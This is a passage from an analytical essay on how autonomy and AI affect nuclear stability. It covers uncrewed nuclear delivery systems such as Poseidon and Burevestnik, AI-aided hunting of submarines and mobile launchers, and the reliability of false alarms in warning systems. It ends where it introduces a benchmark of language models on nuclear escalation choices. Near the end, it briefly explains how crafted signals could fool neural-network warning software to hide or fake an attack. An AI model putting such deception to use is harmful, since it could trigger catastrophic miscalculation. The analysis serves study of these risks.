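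Ordinary accidents may be a larger problem than hacking. Suppose a fleet loses one aircraft in every 100,000 flight hours. Twenty aircraft in the air all year would fly 175,200 hours, so the air force should expect to lose nearly two a year with nuclear weapons on board. Crews do not eliminate this danger. The United States kept B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear bombs during the 1960s and stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. Removing the crew would save lives in such a crash, but nobody on board could try to land a damaged aircraft.

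The endurance flights of Zephyr and Skydweller in 2025 and 2026 both ended in the sea. An undisclosed problem forced Zephyr's operator to end its record flight by ditching it in an area of the Indian Ocean set aside for the purpose, and Skydweller sank to the seabed. Both companies described the descent as controlled. That is an acceptable outcome for a surveillance aircraft, but it would not be for one carrying a nuclear bomb.

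### The B-21 and official attitudes

The Air Force has consistently expressed caution about uncrewed nuclear bombers. In a 2013 report on the future of remotely piloted aircraft, which Horowitz and colleagues quote, it warned that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then it might not consider the mission. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the American bomber and missile forces, said the service planned to give the new B-21 bomber a crew. "I like the man in the loop," he said, particularly for nuclear missions.

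Officials have described the B-21 bomber as optionally manned since its early planning, and Depp and Scharre wrote in January 2024 that it was in production and would later be able to fly without a crew. The first aircraft flew in November 2023 and a second joined the tests in September 2025. The bomber is also designed to carry nuclear weapons, so the United States will eventually own an aircraft that can do both, even if it never flies one uncrewed with nuclear weapons aboard. A rival watching a B-21 on radar could not tell whether it had a crew.

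Depp and Scharre pointed out that Rand's preference was not official policy. They wanted the Pentagon to declare that it would not put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle that can return, including large undersea drones. The Pentagon would give up little by declaring this if the generals already oppose the idea, and engineers would have a clear instruction before the technology makes the option tempting.

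The evidence that other countries want such bombers is thin. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian Air Force lieutenant general who said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, but a remark about what might be possible in thirty years does not establish that a programme exists. They also cite a report that North Korea might use drones to spread radioactive material over South Korea, but such a drone would be a different and much less destructive weapon.

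### Poseidon

Poseidon, formerly known as Status-6, is an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. A reactor needs neither air nor refuelling, so it can drive the vehicle much farther than the batteries or fuel of an ordinary torpedo could. President Vladimir Putin confirmed Poseidon's existence in March 2018. He said it could attack aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets, and that its speed, depth, manoeuvrability and quietness would help it reach them.

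Published figures for its performance vary widely. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives a length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Horowitz and colleagues use a reported top speed of 70 knots, while El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026) says it could reach 100. Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* gives estimates of its explosive power that range from about 2 to 100 megatons. None of these figures was measured independently.

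Poseidon's autonomy is even less certain. A 2016 Russian article that Horowitz and colleagues cite suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton doubts this and expects its operating modes and route planning to be "simple (read *reliable*) and relatively direct". His view seems more plausible. A vehicle that must travel for days without help benefits greatly from having few things that can go wrong, and it can follow a planned route to a city without AI. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target, an ability that would add the risk of striking the wrong place or even the wrong country.

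Russia's latest announced test of Poseidon took place in October 2025. Putin said that for the first time a submarine had launched Poseidon with its booster engine and the vehicle had then started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". If that is true, the launch and the reactor both worked, but he did not claim that the vehicle had crossed an ocean or found a target. In May 2026, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, he said that work on Poseidon and Burevestnik was "in the final stage", which implies that neither was finished.

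The *Khabarovsk*, the submarine meant to carry Poseidon, is late too. It was due to join the Russian navy in 2020 and can reportedly carry six Poseidons. According to Nilsen, it first put to sea on 17 August 2026, a date that comes from Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. El Cronista reports that it still had to complete its trials and obtain the navy's acceptance. Another submarine, the *Belgorod*, has carried the weapon for tests. On this evidence, Poseidon is a real programme in advanced testing, but Russia has not shown that the weapon is ready for use.

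Russia presents its Poseidon torpedo as an answer to American missile defences. In the earlier example, a surprise attack would cut a state's arsenal from 200 warheads to 20. If the attacker could then shoot down 15 of those, only five would get through, and a first strike would look less suicidal. Missile defences cannot stop a torpedo, so Russian leaders who trusted Poseidon might worry less about being disarmed and feel less need to launch on warning.

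Horowitz and colleagues accept the logic but think the benefit would be marginal, because a torpedo can hit only targets on or near the coast and cannot reach missile silos or inland command posts and cities. They make an exception for countries whose important targets are mostly coastal, or that would suffer badly from fallout blown inland. The number of weapons also matters. Richard Connolly, a specialist in Russian defence policy, regards Poseidon as a niche capability that Russia is not producing in quantity, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, which summarises a Telegraph article.

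Russian leaders might also be more willing to use a nuclear weapon first in a losing conventional war if they thought Poseidon could reliably destroy an aircraft carrier group. This would be a limited nuclear attack meant to end the fighting, and it would not depend on disarming the United States. Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether this possibility would restrain Western governments or lead them to promise a nuclear response.

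### Two days in the water

Poseidon is fast for an underwater vehicle but extremely slow for a nuclear weapon. Its travel time in hours is the distance in nautical miles divided by its speed in knots.

| Route to New York | Distance | At 70 knots | At 100 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| From near Bermuda | 750 nautical miles | 11 hours | 7.5 hours |
| From the Denmark Strait | 2,900 nautical miles | 41 hours | 29 hours |
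| From the Barents Sea | 4,000 nautical miles | 57 hours | 40 hours |

Horowitz and colleagues chose the routes and the 70-knot speed, and assume that the vehicle travels directly and at full speed. Taking a detour to avoid detection or slowing down to make less noise would lengthen the trip. At 35 knots, the trip from the Barents Sea would take almost five days.

A disarming strike has to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. If American sensors picked up Poseidon on the first day, its targets would have plenty of time to move or retaliate, and it could not reach the silos anyway. Retaliation against a city does not have to be that fast, because the city will still be there two days later. An attacker who knows that the torpedo is coming also cannot easily prevent the retaliation by destroying Russia's remaining missiles. For this reason Nilsen describes Poseidon as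 a second-strike weapon, which would arrive after the two sides had exchanged their first warheads.

This argument is less reassuring if a Poseidon can wait near its target. William Alberque, a former NATO and American arms control official, told the Telegraph that the torpedo could theoretically remain at sea for a long time, and the newspaper's analysis named American, British and French submarine bases as possible targets. A Poseidon waiting 35 nautical miles offshore could reach the coast in half an hour at 70 knots, about the flight time of an ICBM from Russia. Several could destroy the submarines in port at the start of a war.

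Even a successful attack would not destroy the submarines already at sea, which could retaliate against Russia with hundreds of warheads. To wait near an enemy's coast, a torpedo would also have to run for weeks without repair, and Sutton's doubts about how quiet it is make it harder to assume that it would stay undetected. The danger still deserves some attention because a torpedo on patrol would behave like an uncrewed platform, and ordering its release would no longer mean deciding to attack.

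The slow journey creates a problem for a government that wants to stop fighting. Suppose a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea launches Poseidon at New York at noon on Monday, and the Russian and American governments agree to a ceasefire at six on Tuesday evening. By then the torpedo has covered 2,100 nautical miles and has 1,900 left. It will reach New York at about nine on Wednesday evening, so Moscow has 27 hours to prevent a nuclear explosion.

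Russia could recall the vehicle after launch if the vehicle could receive the order. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, and a vehicle near its claimed depth of 1,000 metres would be especially hard to reach. Designers could make it rise at set times to listen for orders, but this would make it easier to find. They could also make it turn back unless it received a further order to proceed, but then Russia's enemies could defeat it by destroying the transmitters, as Russia would expect them to do in a nuclear war. Russia has not said publicly which arrangement it uses, if any.

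If recall failed, Moscow could still warn Washington and reveal the torpedo's route. American forces would then have to find and destroy a weapon that Russia had designed to evade them. Washington would also have to decide whether to believe that the recall had failed. If it concluded that Moscow was lying, it might resume the war before the torpedo arrived.

Slowness is therefore an advantage only when the weapon can be recalled. Leaders can change their minds during a bomber's ten-hour flight, but a torpedo that cannot receive signals leaves them two days to negotiate under a threat they can no longer withdraw. A recall system reduces this danger, but anyone who could imitate its signal could turn the weapon back or perhaps redirect it.

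### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It is thought to pass air through its reactor, which heats the air so that it expands and drives the missile forward. The reactor can keep the missile flying for much longer than an ordinary cruise missile, which flies only until its fuel runs out. The air can pick up radioactive material in the reactor, so the missile may leave a radioactive trail.

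Putin said in 2018 that the missile would fly low, avoid detection and follow an unpredictable path. Its enormous range is meant to let it fly around radars and defences. Russian descriptions also mention evasive manoeuvres, but these do not require much autonomy, because a missile could perform them by following a course that people programmed before launch.

American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests of the Burevestnik cruise missile by 2019 and judged only two partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026). In August 2019, an explosion linked to the programme killed five employees of Rosatom, the Russian nuclear corporation, near the village of Nyonoksa. Two more people reportedly died later.

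The Russian military claimed a much better result in October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, or roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about as fast as an airliner. The defence ministry released no video, but Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"* in the Ukrainian outlet Focus. That confirmation makes the claim considerably more credible, but one long flight is not enough to establish that the missile is reliable or accurate, or that it could get past air defences.

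Russia also seems not to have finished testing. Gerasimov said after the October flight that the tests were complete, and Putin ordered preparations for deployment. But The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that two aircraft that track missile tests arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in August 2026. A Norwegian analyst told the outlet that another Burevestnik test might be coming. The aircraft are evidence only of preparations, and militaries also test weapons they have already adopted. Still, Putin spoke of a "final stage" in May, so deployment by the end of the summer looks doubtful.

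At airliner speed, Burevestnik would take over eight hours to cover 8,000 kilometres. Like Poseidon, it would therefore be a weak disarming weapon if sensors detected it, although it could reach inland targets. If nobody detected it, it could strike a command post without warning, which is the danger Blair saw in stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines. Those missiles would have a short trip from the coast, whereas Burevestnik would have to stay hidden for hours, perhaps while trailing radioactive material. Russia would therefore take a great risk by relying on it to begin a war. Patrycja Bazylczyk, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks its main purpose is to put psychological pressure on the United States and the West.

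Burevestnik's endurance would matter more if Russia kept the missile in the air during a crisis, waiting for an order to strike. There is no public evidence that it can do this. If it could, a government that detected one in flight would have to decide whether it was on a test, on patrol or on its way to a target, and Russia might be unable to prove the answer without bringing it down.

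## Persistent searching for submarines and mobile missiles

Uncrewed craft that might carry a nuclear weapon in the air or under water for weeks could also carry a sensor for that long. Even an unarmed craft that follows a missile submarine, or watches the roads around a missile base, can help destroy a state's second-strike capability if it reports an accurate position to forces that can attack at once. Horowitz and colleagues observe that hidden forces survive largely because an attacker has trouble finding mobile missiles and submarines and then tracking them until a weapon arrives. Machines that search continuously could, in principle, make both tasks easier.

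### Following a missile submarine

An attacker has to detect, classify and locate each submarine, keep tracking it and bring a weapon within range. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), a study of Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines, explains why the targeting steps are hard.

Submarine detection relies mainly on sound. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without giving the listener away. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, but a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect it. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, which estimated that an array towed by an American ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres. A much larger array on the seabed might detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres.

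The hunter must then classify the sound. An attack submarine or a decoy playing a recording can sound like a missile submarine, especially in shallow water, which filters out some of the frequencies that distinguish them.

Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but at best a rough distance. A listener that is faster and more agile than its target can locate it alone by manoeuvring and comparing directions. Otherwise, several listeners have to communicate and combine their readings.

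Tracking a submarine continuously is harder than detecting it once. A submarine that travels at 9 kilometres an hour and goes unobserved for six hours could be anywhere in a circle of about 9,000 square kilometres. If the attacker has no torpedo or other weapon within range, it has to keep following the submarine until one arrives.

American attack submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". But the American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones, an advantage Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain over Russia or China. Modern submarines are so hard to detect that a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

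### Following a launcher on land

North Korea, China and Russia use mobile launchers, and in some cases elaborate tunnels, to move their long-range missiles, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Finding and following these launchers takes the same five steps. Satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky to detect a launcher, while radar satellites can work at night and through cloud. Analysts then have to distinguish the launcher from ordinary lorries and decoys, fix its position and keep track of it when it drives into a tunnel or under trees.

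A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view, and a mobile missile launcher can move before the next satellite arrives, perhaps at 40 kilometres an hour and in any direction.

| Time from last sighting to the weapon's arrival | Farthest the launcher could go | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 km² |

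Roads and terrain would reduce these areas considerably, but the table still shows why a drone that can stay overhead is appealing. It removes the gap between sightings and, if it is armed, most of the weapon's travel time. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to arrive, so its target would have to stay still or somebody would have to update the missile's course in flight. But a drone circling over a rival's missile bases would have to survive that rival's air defences.

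Machine learning could help most with the volume of data. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, argues that launchers have long been safe partly because sensors collected far more data than human analysts could examine. Software can search all of the data for a launcher's shape or for unusual traffic near a base. But it cannot find a launcher in an area that no satellite photographed, and a launcher found in yesterday's image may be hundreds of kilometres away today.

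### The case that survivability is weakening

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) gives the best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States have relied on hardening, such as putting missiles in concrete silos, and on concealment to protect these forces. According to a summary of Lieber's talk at King's College London, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment.

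A standard approximation shows why accuracy matters so much against a silo:

**chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ c)²)**

Here *r* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and *c* is the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If both are 200 metres, a working warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance reduces *c* to 100 metres, the chance rises to 94 per cent. The attacker can then assign fewer warheads to each silo and keep more for other targets.

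Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Their claim about deterrence is more convincing than their advice, because a rival that sees its weapons becoming more vulnerable has more reason to fire them early. The claim also applies to some weapons more than others. Accuracy alone can make a silo vulnerable because it cannot move, but a submarine must be found before an accurate weapon can hit it.

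### Sensors, batteries and false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that an underwater sensor detects every submarine within 10 kilometres. It covers about 314 square kilometres, so a million square kilometres of ocean would need about 3,200 sensors. The circles must overlap to avoid gaps, which raises the number to about 3,850 even with the most efficient pattern. If uncrewed vehicles carry the sensors and spend half their time recharging, travelling or under repair, the fleet would need about 7,700 vehicles, without allowing for losses.

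The result depends heavily on the detection radius.

| Detection radius | Area covered by one sensor | Sensors per million km², before overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 28 km² | 35,400 |
| 10 km | 314 km² | 3,200 |
| 30 km | 2,830 km² | 350 |

Software that extended each sensor's listening range by a fifth would reduce the number of sensors needed by about 30 per cent. But American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so an opponent would still need a very large fleet.

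Uncrewed underwater vehicles also run out of energy long before nuclear submarines, which can stay submerged for months. Stefanick reports a calculation from China's Dalian Naval Academy that an American vehicle called Proteus, fitted with a hypothetical hydrogen-and-oxygen power source, could travel about 2,780 kilometres in twelve days at 9.3 kilometres an hour. At twice that speed, it would last about 30 hours. Diesel engines would give a vehicle more range but make it noisy, and a small reactor would need so much quieting that the vehicle would cost nearly as much as a crewed submarine.

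The vehicles could follow a submarine in relays, but each would have to call its replacement. Radio is of little use under water, so the call would probably have to be a sound, which might alert the submarine. Stefanick assumes that the vehicles can communicate over 10 kilometres, which he considers a high estimate. Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 vehicles waiting on a grid. Better batteries would not reduce that number, because it depends on how far the vehicles can communicate.

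False alarms add to the work. If each of the 3,200 sensors in the illustration tested for a submarine once a minute, the network would make 4.6 million tests a day. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 46 false alarms a day, in an area that might contain only five submarines. Operators could make the sensors less sensitive, but would then miss more of the quietest submarines. Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail completely once false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power.

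The defender can deliberately create more false targets. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat-V, an uncrewed vehicle with a range of over 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Launchers on land can also use decoys, which may fool the software that searches for them.

Specialists disagree about how much such deception would achieve. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017. At one of them, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a state's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes, disagreed. They argued that most learning software is inherently open to manipulation and that states could exploit this to hide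 their launchers. At a later workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications network instead of the AI. This may be more dependable, since it works however good the software is.

### Finding nearly every weapon at once

A disarming strike has to destroy almost the whole force. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three will survive. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 61 per cent. In reality, one failed satellite or one successful type of decoy could save many launchers together, so the chances are not independent.

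The attacks also have to be nearly simultaneous. The first explosion warns the defender, who can then fire or move whatever is left.

Stefanick's example shows how difficult this timing would be. Ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either Russian or Chinese patrols. He assumes, unrealistically, that the hunters detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms, know which region each target is in and meet no opposition. The search takes 63 days if the targets stay still. If they move about at a few kilometres an hour, it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. A hunter that finds the first submarine in the second week may therefore have to follow it for months while the others keep looking. The same force would need ten times as long to search an area ten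 times as large.

Some analysts go further and argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker would fear a small chance of retaliation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes this as the optimistic end of the debate. This view is reasonable in a calm period, but a search that finds most of the weapons could still matter to a leader who already expects nuclear war.

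### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Predictions that submarines will soon be unable to hide are common. The subtitle of Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleues' *Transparent Oceans?* warns that avoiding detection may become "insuperable". David Stupples, an engineering professor, thinks AI is already making the ocean transparent to machines, and has suggested the mid-2030s as a date. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly with official approval, claim that one anti-submarine system cuts the survival of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. It also cites Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, who caution that the system would need layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how particular submarines sound.

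Sanchez (2026) is more sceptical. In a technical study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, he examined the technologies that appear most often in the debate and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, could improve detection. He expects this improvement to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In a seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explains that quantum sensors do not address the present obstacles, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. He judged the AI from unclassified research, so he could have missed a secret breakthrough.

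Stefanick describes similar limits on satellite sensors. Lasers cannot penetrate thick cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. Radar can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine leaves on the surface, but the chance falls sharply when the submarine is slow and deep, as a missile submarine on patrol usually is.

A more exotic method uses antineutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and that seawater does not block. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, modelled a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar. It would detect about half of the submarines that passed at the greatest distance the strait allows. Matching that performance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about 133 detectors. The study is an idealised first estimate by an independent researcher, but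 it illustrates why new sensors are most useful in narrow passages. Missile submarines with a whole ocean available can often avoid such passages.

Uncrewed anti-submarine craft may help the defender more than the hunter. A vehicle protecting submarines near its own coast can recharge at a dock, communicate through seabed cables and use active sonar without needing to stay hidden. A vehicle hunting in the same waters has to stay quiet and operate far from support. If the defender is three times as likely as the hunter to make a detection on any given day, the defender will detect first in about three cases out of four. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a follower past friendly sensors. For these reasons, Stefanick expects protection to improve faster than the threat over the next twenty years.

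The evidence therefore does not support the claim that AI has made quiet missile submarines vulnerable. It is less reassuring for a state with noisy submarines, or with only one or two at sea. The Belfer Center's summary of Sanchez's article limits his conclusion to "currently survivable" forces, which excludes any that a rival can already track. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will also affect how well submarines can hide, by altering how sound travels underwater.

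Mobile launchers on land are probably in more danger than submarines, because satellites and aircraft can observe the ground far better than the deep ocean. The difference is hard to estimate because governments keep the performance of their tracking software secret. Past experience is a reason not to be complacent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that Americans had underestimated the pace of military technology for over a decade, including North Korea's missile programme and China's advances.

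### Disabling missiles before launch

Military planners call operations against a missile before it leaves the ground "left of launch", because they picture an attack as a timeline that runs from left to right. These operations can include bombing the launcher, jamming its communications, corrupting its software or sabotaging parts before the factory installs them. A hidden fault in a component that every missile shares could disable launchers that the attacker has never found, so the attacker could avoid much of the searching described above. But the attacker can rarely test the sabotage under real conditions, and the victim might discover and repair it without anyone outside noticing.

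In the best-known case, The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many tests then failed, but poor engineering could explain the failures just as well. North Korea also successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017.

Public evidence about AI in these operations is limited. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was paying for secret research into using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Such a capability would help an attacker choose where and when to act. The report does not show that AI has ever disabled a missile, and no government has publicly claimed that it has.

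### When leaders believe their weapons are exposed

Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers and its rival can track ten of them, so 30 would survive an attack. If the state's leader believes the rival can track 38, the leader will expect only two to survive and will act on that belief in a crisis. Geist and Lohn made this point about AI in 2018, writing that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They added that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than a working one, presumably because the threatened state still has weapons to use and a reason to use them soon.

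A leader could also make the opposite mistake, ordering a first strike in the belief that an impressive tracking display shows every launcher. The leader might discover that some were missing only when the other side used them to retaliate.

Neither government can easily correct the other's mistake. The hunter will not reveal how poorly its sensors perform, because the defender could then exploit the gaps, and the defender would doubt the admission anyway. The defender cannot prove that its submarines are well hidden without revealing where some of them are. It can check whether anything is following them, as navies did in the Cold War, but a search that finds nothing may mean only that the follower is very quiet. A defender that remains unsure may disperse its forces or prepare to launch them sooner, even if nothing was following its submarines.

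## Consistency: machine judgments in nuclear warning and advice

A government that fears an attack on its weapons needs a warning system that works equally well at any hour. Officers in a warning centre may spend years watching for an attack that never comes, then have a few minutes to judge an alarm while tired or frightened. A conventional program applies the same tests to the same signal every time and does not skip steps because of fatigue or fear. Horowitz and colleagues think that this kind of automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and accidents less likely.

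Consistency also makes a program easier to repair. Engineers can record the signals that caused a false alarm, change the software and replay the recording to check that it no longer triggers the alarm. They can't test an officer this way because the officer will remember what happened the first time.

Machine consistency is limited because a program gives the same output only for the same input, and no two missile launches look exactly alike to a satellite. If a signal is close to the program's alarm threshold, a thin cloud may change the result.

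### One fault in many places

A program can be consistently wrong. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The crossing triggered the same software fault in all eight. Eight human navigators would probably not have all made the same mistake, and one of them might have corrected the others.

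Nuclear warning had a similar failure in October 1960, when the new American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack. Its signals had bounced off the rising moon, and its computers treated the echoes as missiles. The designers had planned for objects a few thousand kilometres away, not one nearly 400,000 kilometres away. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

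The Thule radar could have repeated its false alarm when the moon returned to the same position, and another radar of the same design in the same place would have made the same error. But once engineers knew the cause, they could easily fix the error permanently by making the system reject echoes from the moon.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch for Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the flames of American rockets, when the system reported one launch and then four more. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

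Petrov later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and no other sensor confirmed an attack. He also said afterwards that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reasoning was sound, because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union and would have invited a devastating reply. Oko's software could detect something that looked like a rocket flame, but it could not assess whether the attack made sense.

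The Petrov case is weaker evidence for keeping humans in the loop than people often suggest. Another officer in his place might have reported an attack, and Petrov himself gave no better than even odds that the alarm was false. His superiors would also have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. The case does show how variation between people can help, since one officer may catch an error that a machine would make every time, though another may miss it.

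### How far to believe an alarm

How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Statisticians call this earlier probability the base rate. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm, then:

**chance that an alarm is real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)**

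Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 1,000,000, and that the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms would be real.

This hypothetical system is extremely good, with one false alarm in about 274 years. If it gave one every ten years, only about 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be real. A government that worries most about missing an attack, as China reportedly does, might still accept the extra false alarms.

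Now suppose that a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack. If the radar's errors are completely independent of the satellites' errors, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 per cent to 99.99 per cent. If the radar has the same fault as the satellites, the chance stays at 9 per cent. Most real systems would fall between these two cases.

| Share of the satellites' false alarms with a cause that also fools the radar | Chance that an attack is real when both report one |
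|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| All | 9% |

If even one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, a double alarm will be wrong about one time in eleven instead of one time in ten thousand.

The United States looks for confirmation of a warning from sensors that rely on different physical principles, because what fools one may not fool another. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite but not a radar, while the moon can fool a radar but not an infrared satellite. But if a single program interpreted the data from both, a fault in that program could make both readings wrong in the same way. Two warning centres running copies of one program would have the same problem if each treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

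The base rate also changes with politics. If a severe crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same satellites would be real about 99 per cent of the time. An officer who underestimated or overestimated that chance would make the same error about the alarm. With these invented numbers, Petrov's 50/50 estimate would have been right if the daily chance of attack had been 1 in 100,000.

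The Soviet leadership tried to use a computer to judge the danger of an American attack. The KGB's VRYAN program, whose name came from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, reportedly weighed tens of thousands of pieces of military, economic and political data. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and a falling score meant the United States might be more tempted to attack. KGB officers abroad also had orders to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late at night in government offices. Some reportedly sent in signs they did not find alarming themselves, because Moscow had asked for them.

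VRYAN could have misled its users even if it added up its data correctly, because leaders who already feared an attack had decided what their officers should look for, and what the officers reported could seem to confirm that fear. Petrov is not known to have used the program's results. But a leader who trusted a low score might have put the daily chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, and would have found an alarm like Petrov's almost impossible to dismiss.

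### What changes when the program learns

These error rates are harder to establish for machine-learning programs because there is a lack of recorded nuclear attacks to train and test them on. A detection rate of 99.9 per cent would measure how well a program recognises simulated attacks, which may differ from an enemy's.

False alarms are easier to study because sensors record ordinary days, but there is still too little data. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, engineers would have to watch it run for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm. Fifty years of recordings with no false alarm would support a claim of only about 1 day in 6,000. The same arithmetic applies to software that follows written rules, but engineers can at least read the rules and look for mistakes. A neural network, the most common kind of learned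 program, stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

A second difficulty is that a program trained to sort signals into "missile" and "not a missile" will normally put every signal into one of the two groups, even if nobody thought to include its source in the training data. It may also give the result a high confidence score, because the score reflects patterns in that data and is not a reliable sign of whether a signal is new. If its developers had left the moon out of the training data, a learned program could have failed at Thule just as the original computers did, and its engineers might have taken longer to find out why.

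An enemy can also design a signal to deceive the program. Researchers have found that carefully altered data can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the networks then in wide use shared this weakness, and that training on deceptive examples reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Consistency makes deception easier, because an enemy who found a signal that fooled one copy of the program could expect it to fool every identical copy until the software changed. The enemy might use the signal to hide a real attack. A third country that wanted to start a war between two others might use it to fake one. Either plan would require getting the signal into a military sensor, which is much harder than altering a photograph, and no public evidence shows that anyone has done this to a nuclear warning system.

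Errors also change how people treat the machine. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, described by Horowitz and colleagues, people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human after a mistake. A few false alarms could therefore lead officers to dismiss a real one. Automation bias has the opposite effect, and a warning centre could suffer from both at different times.

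### Do language models give the same answer twice?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often less consistent than older software. A model usually writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each partly by chance from several probable continuations, so the same question can produce different answers. This matters for nuclear policy even if no model controls the weapons, because officials might use models to summarise intelligence or draft options for a leader.

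The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country each model advised and the wording of the scenario, which produced 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each model. In about half of the scenarios the model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

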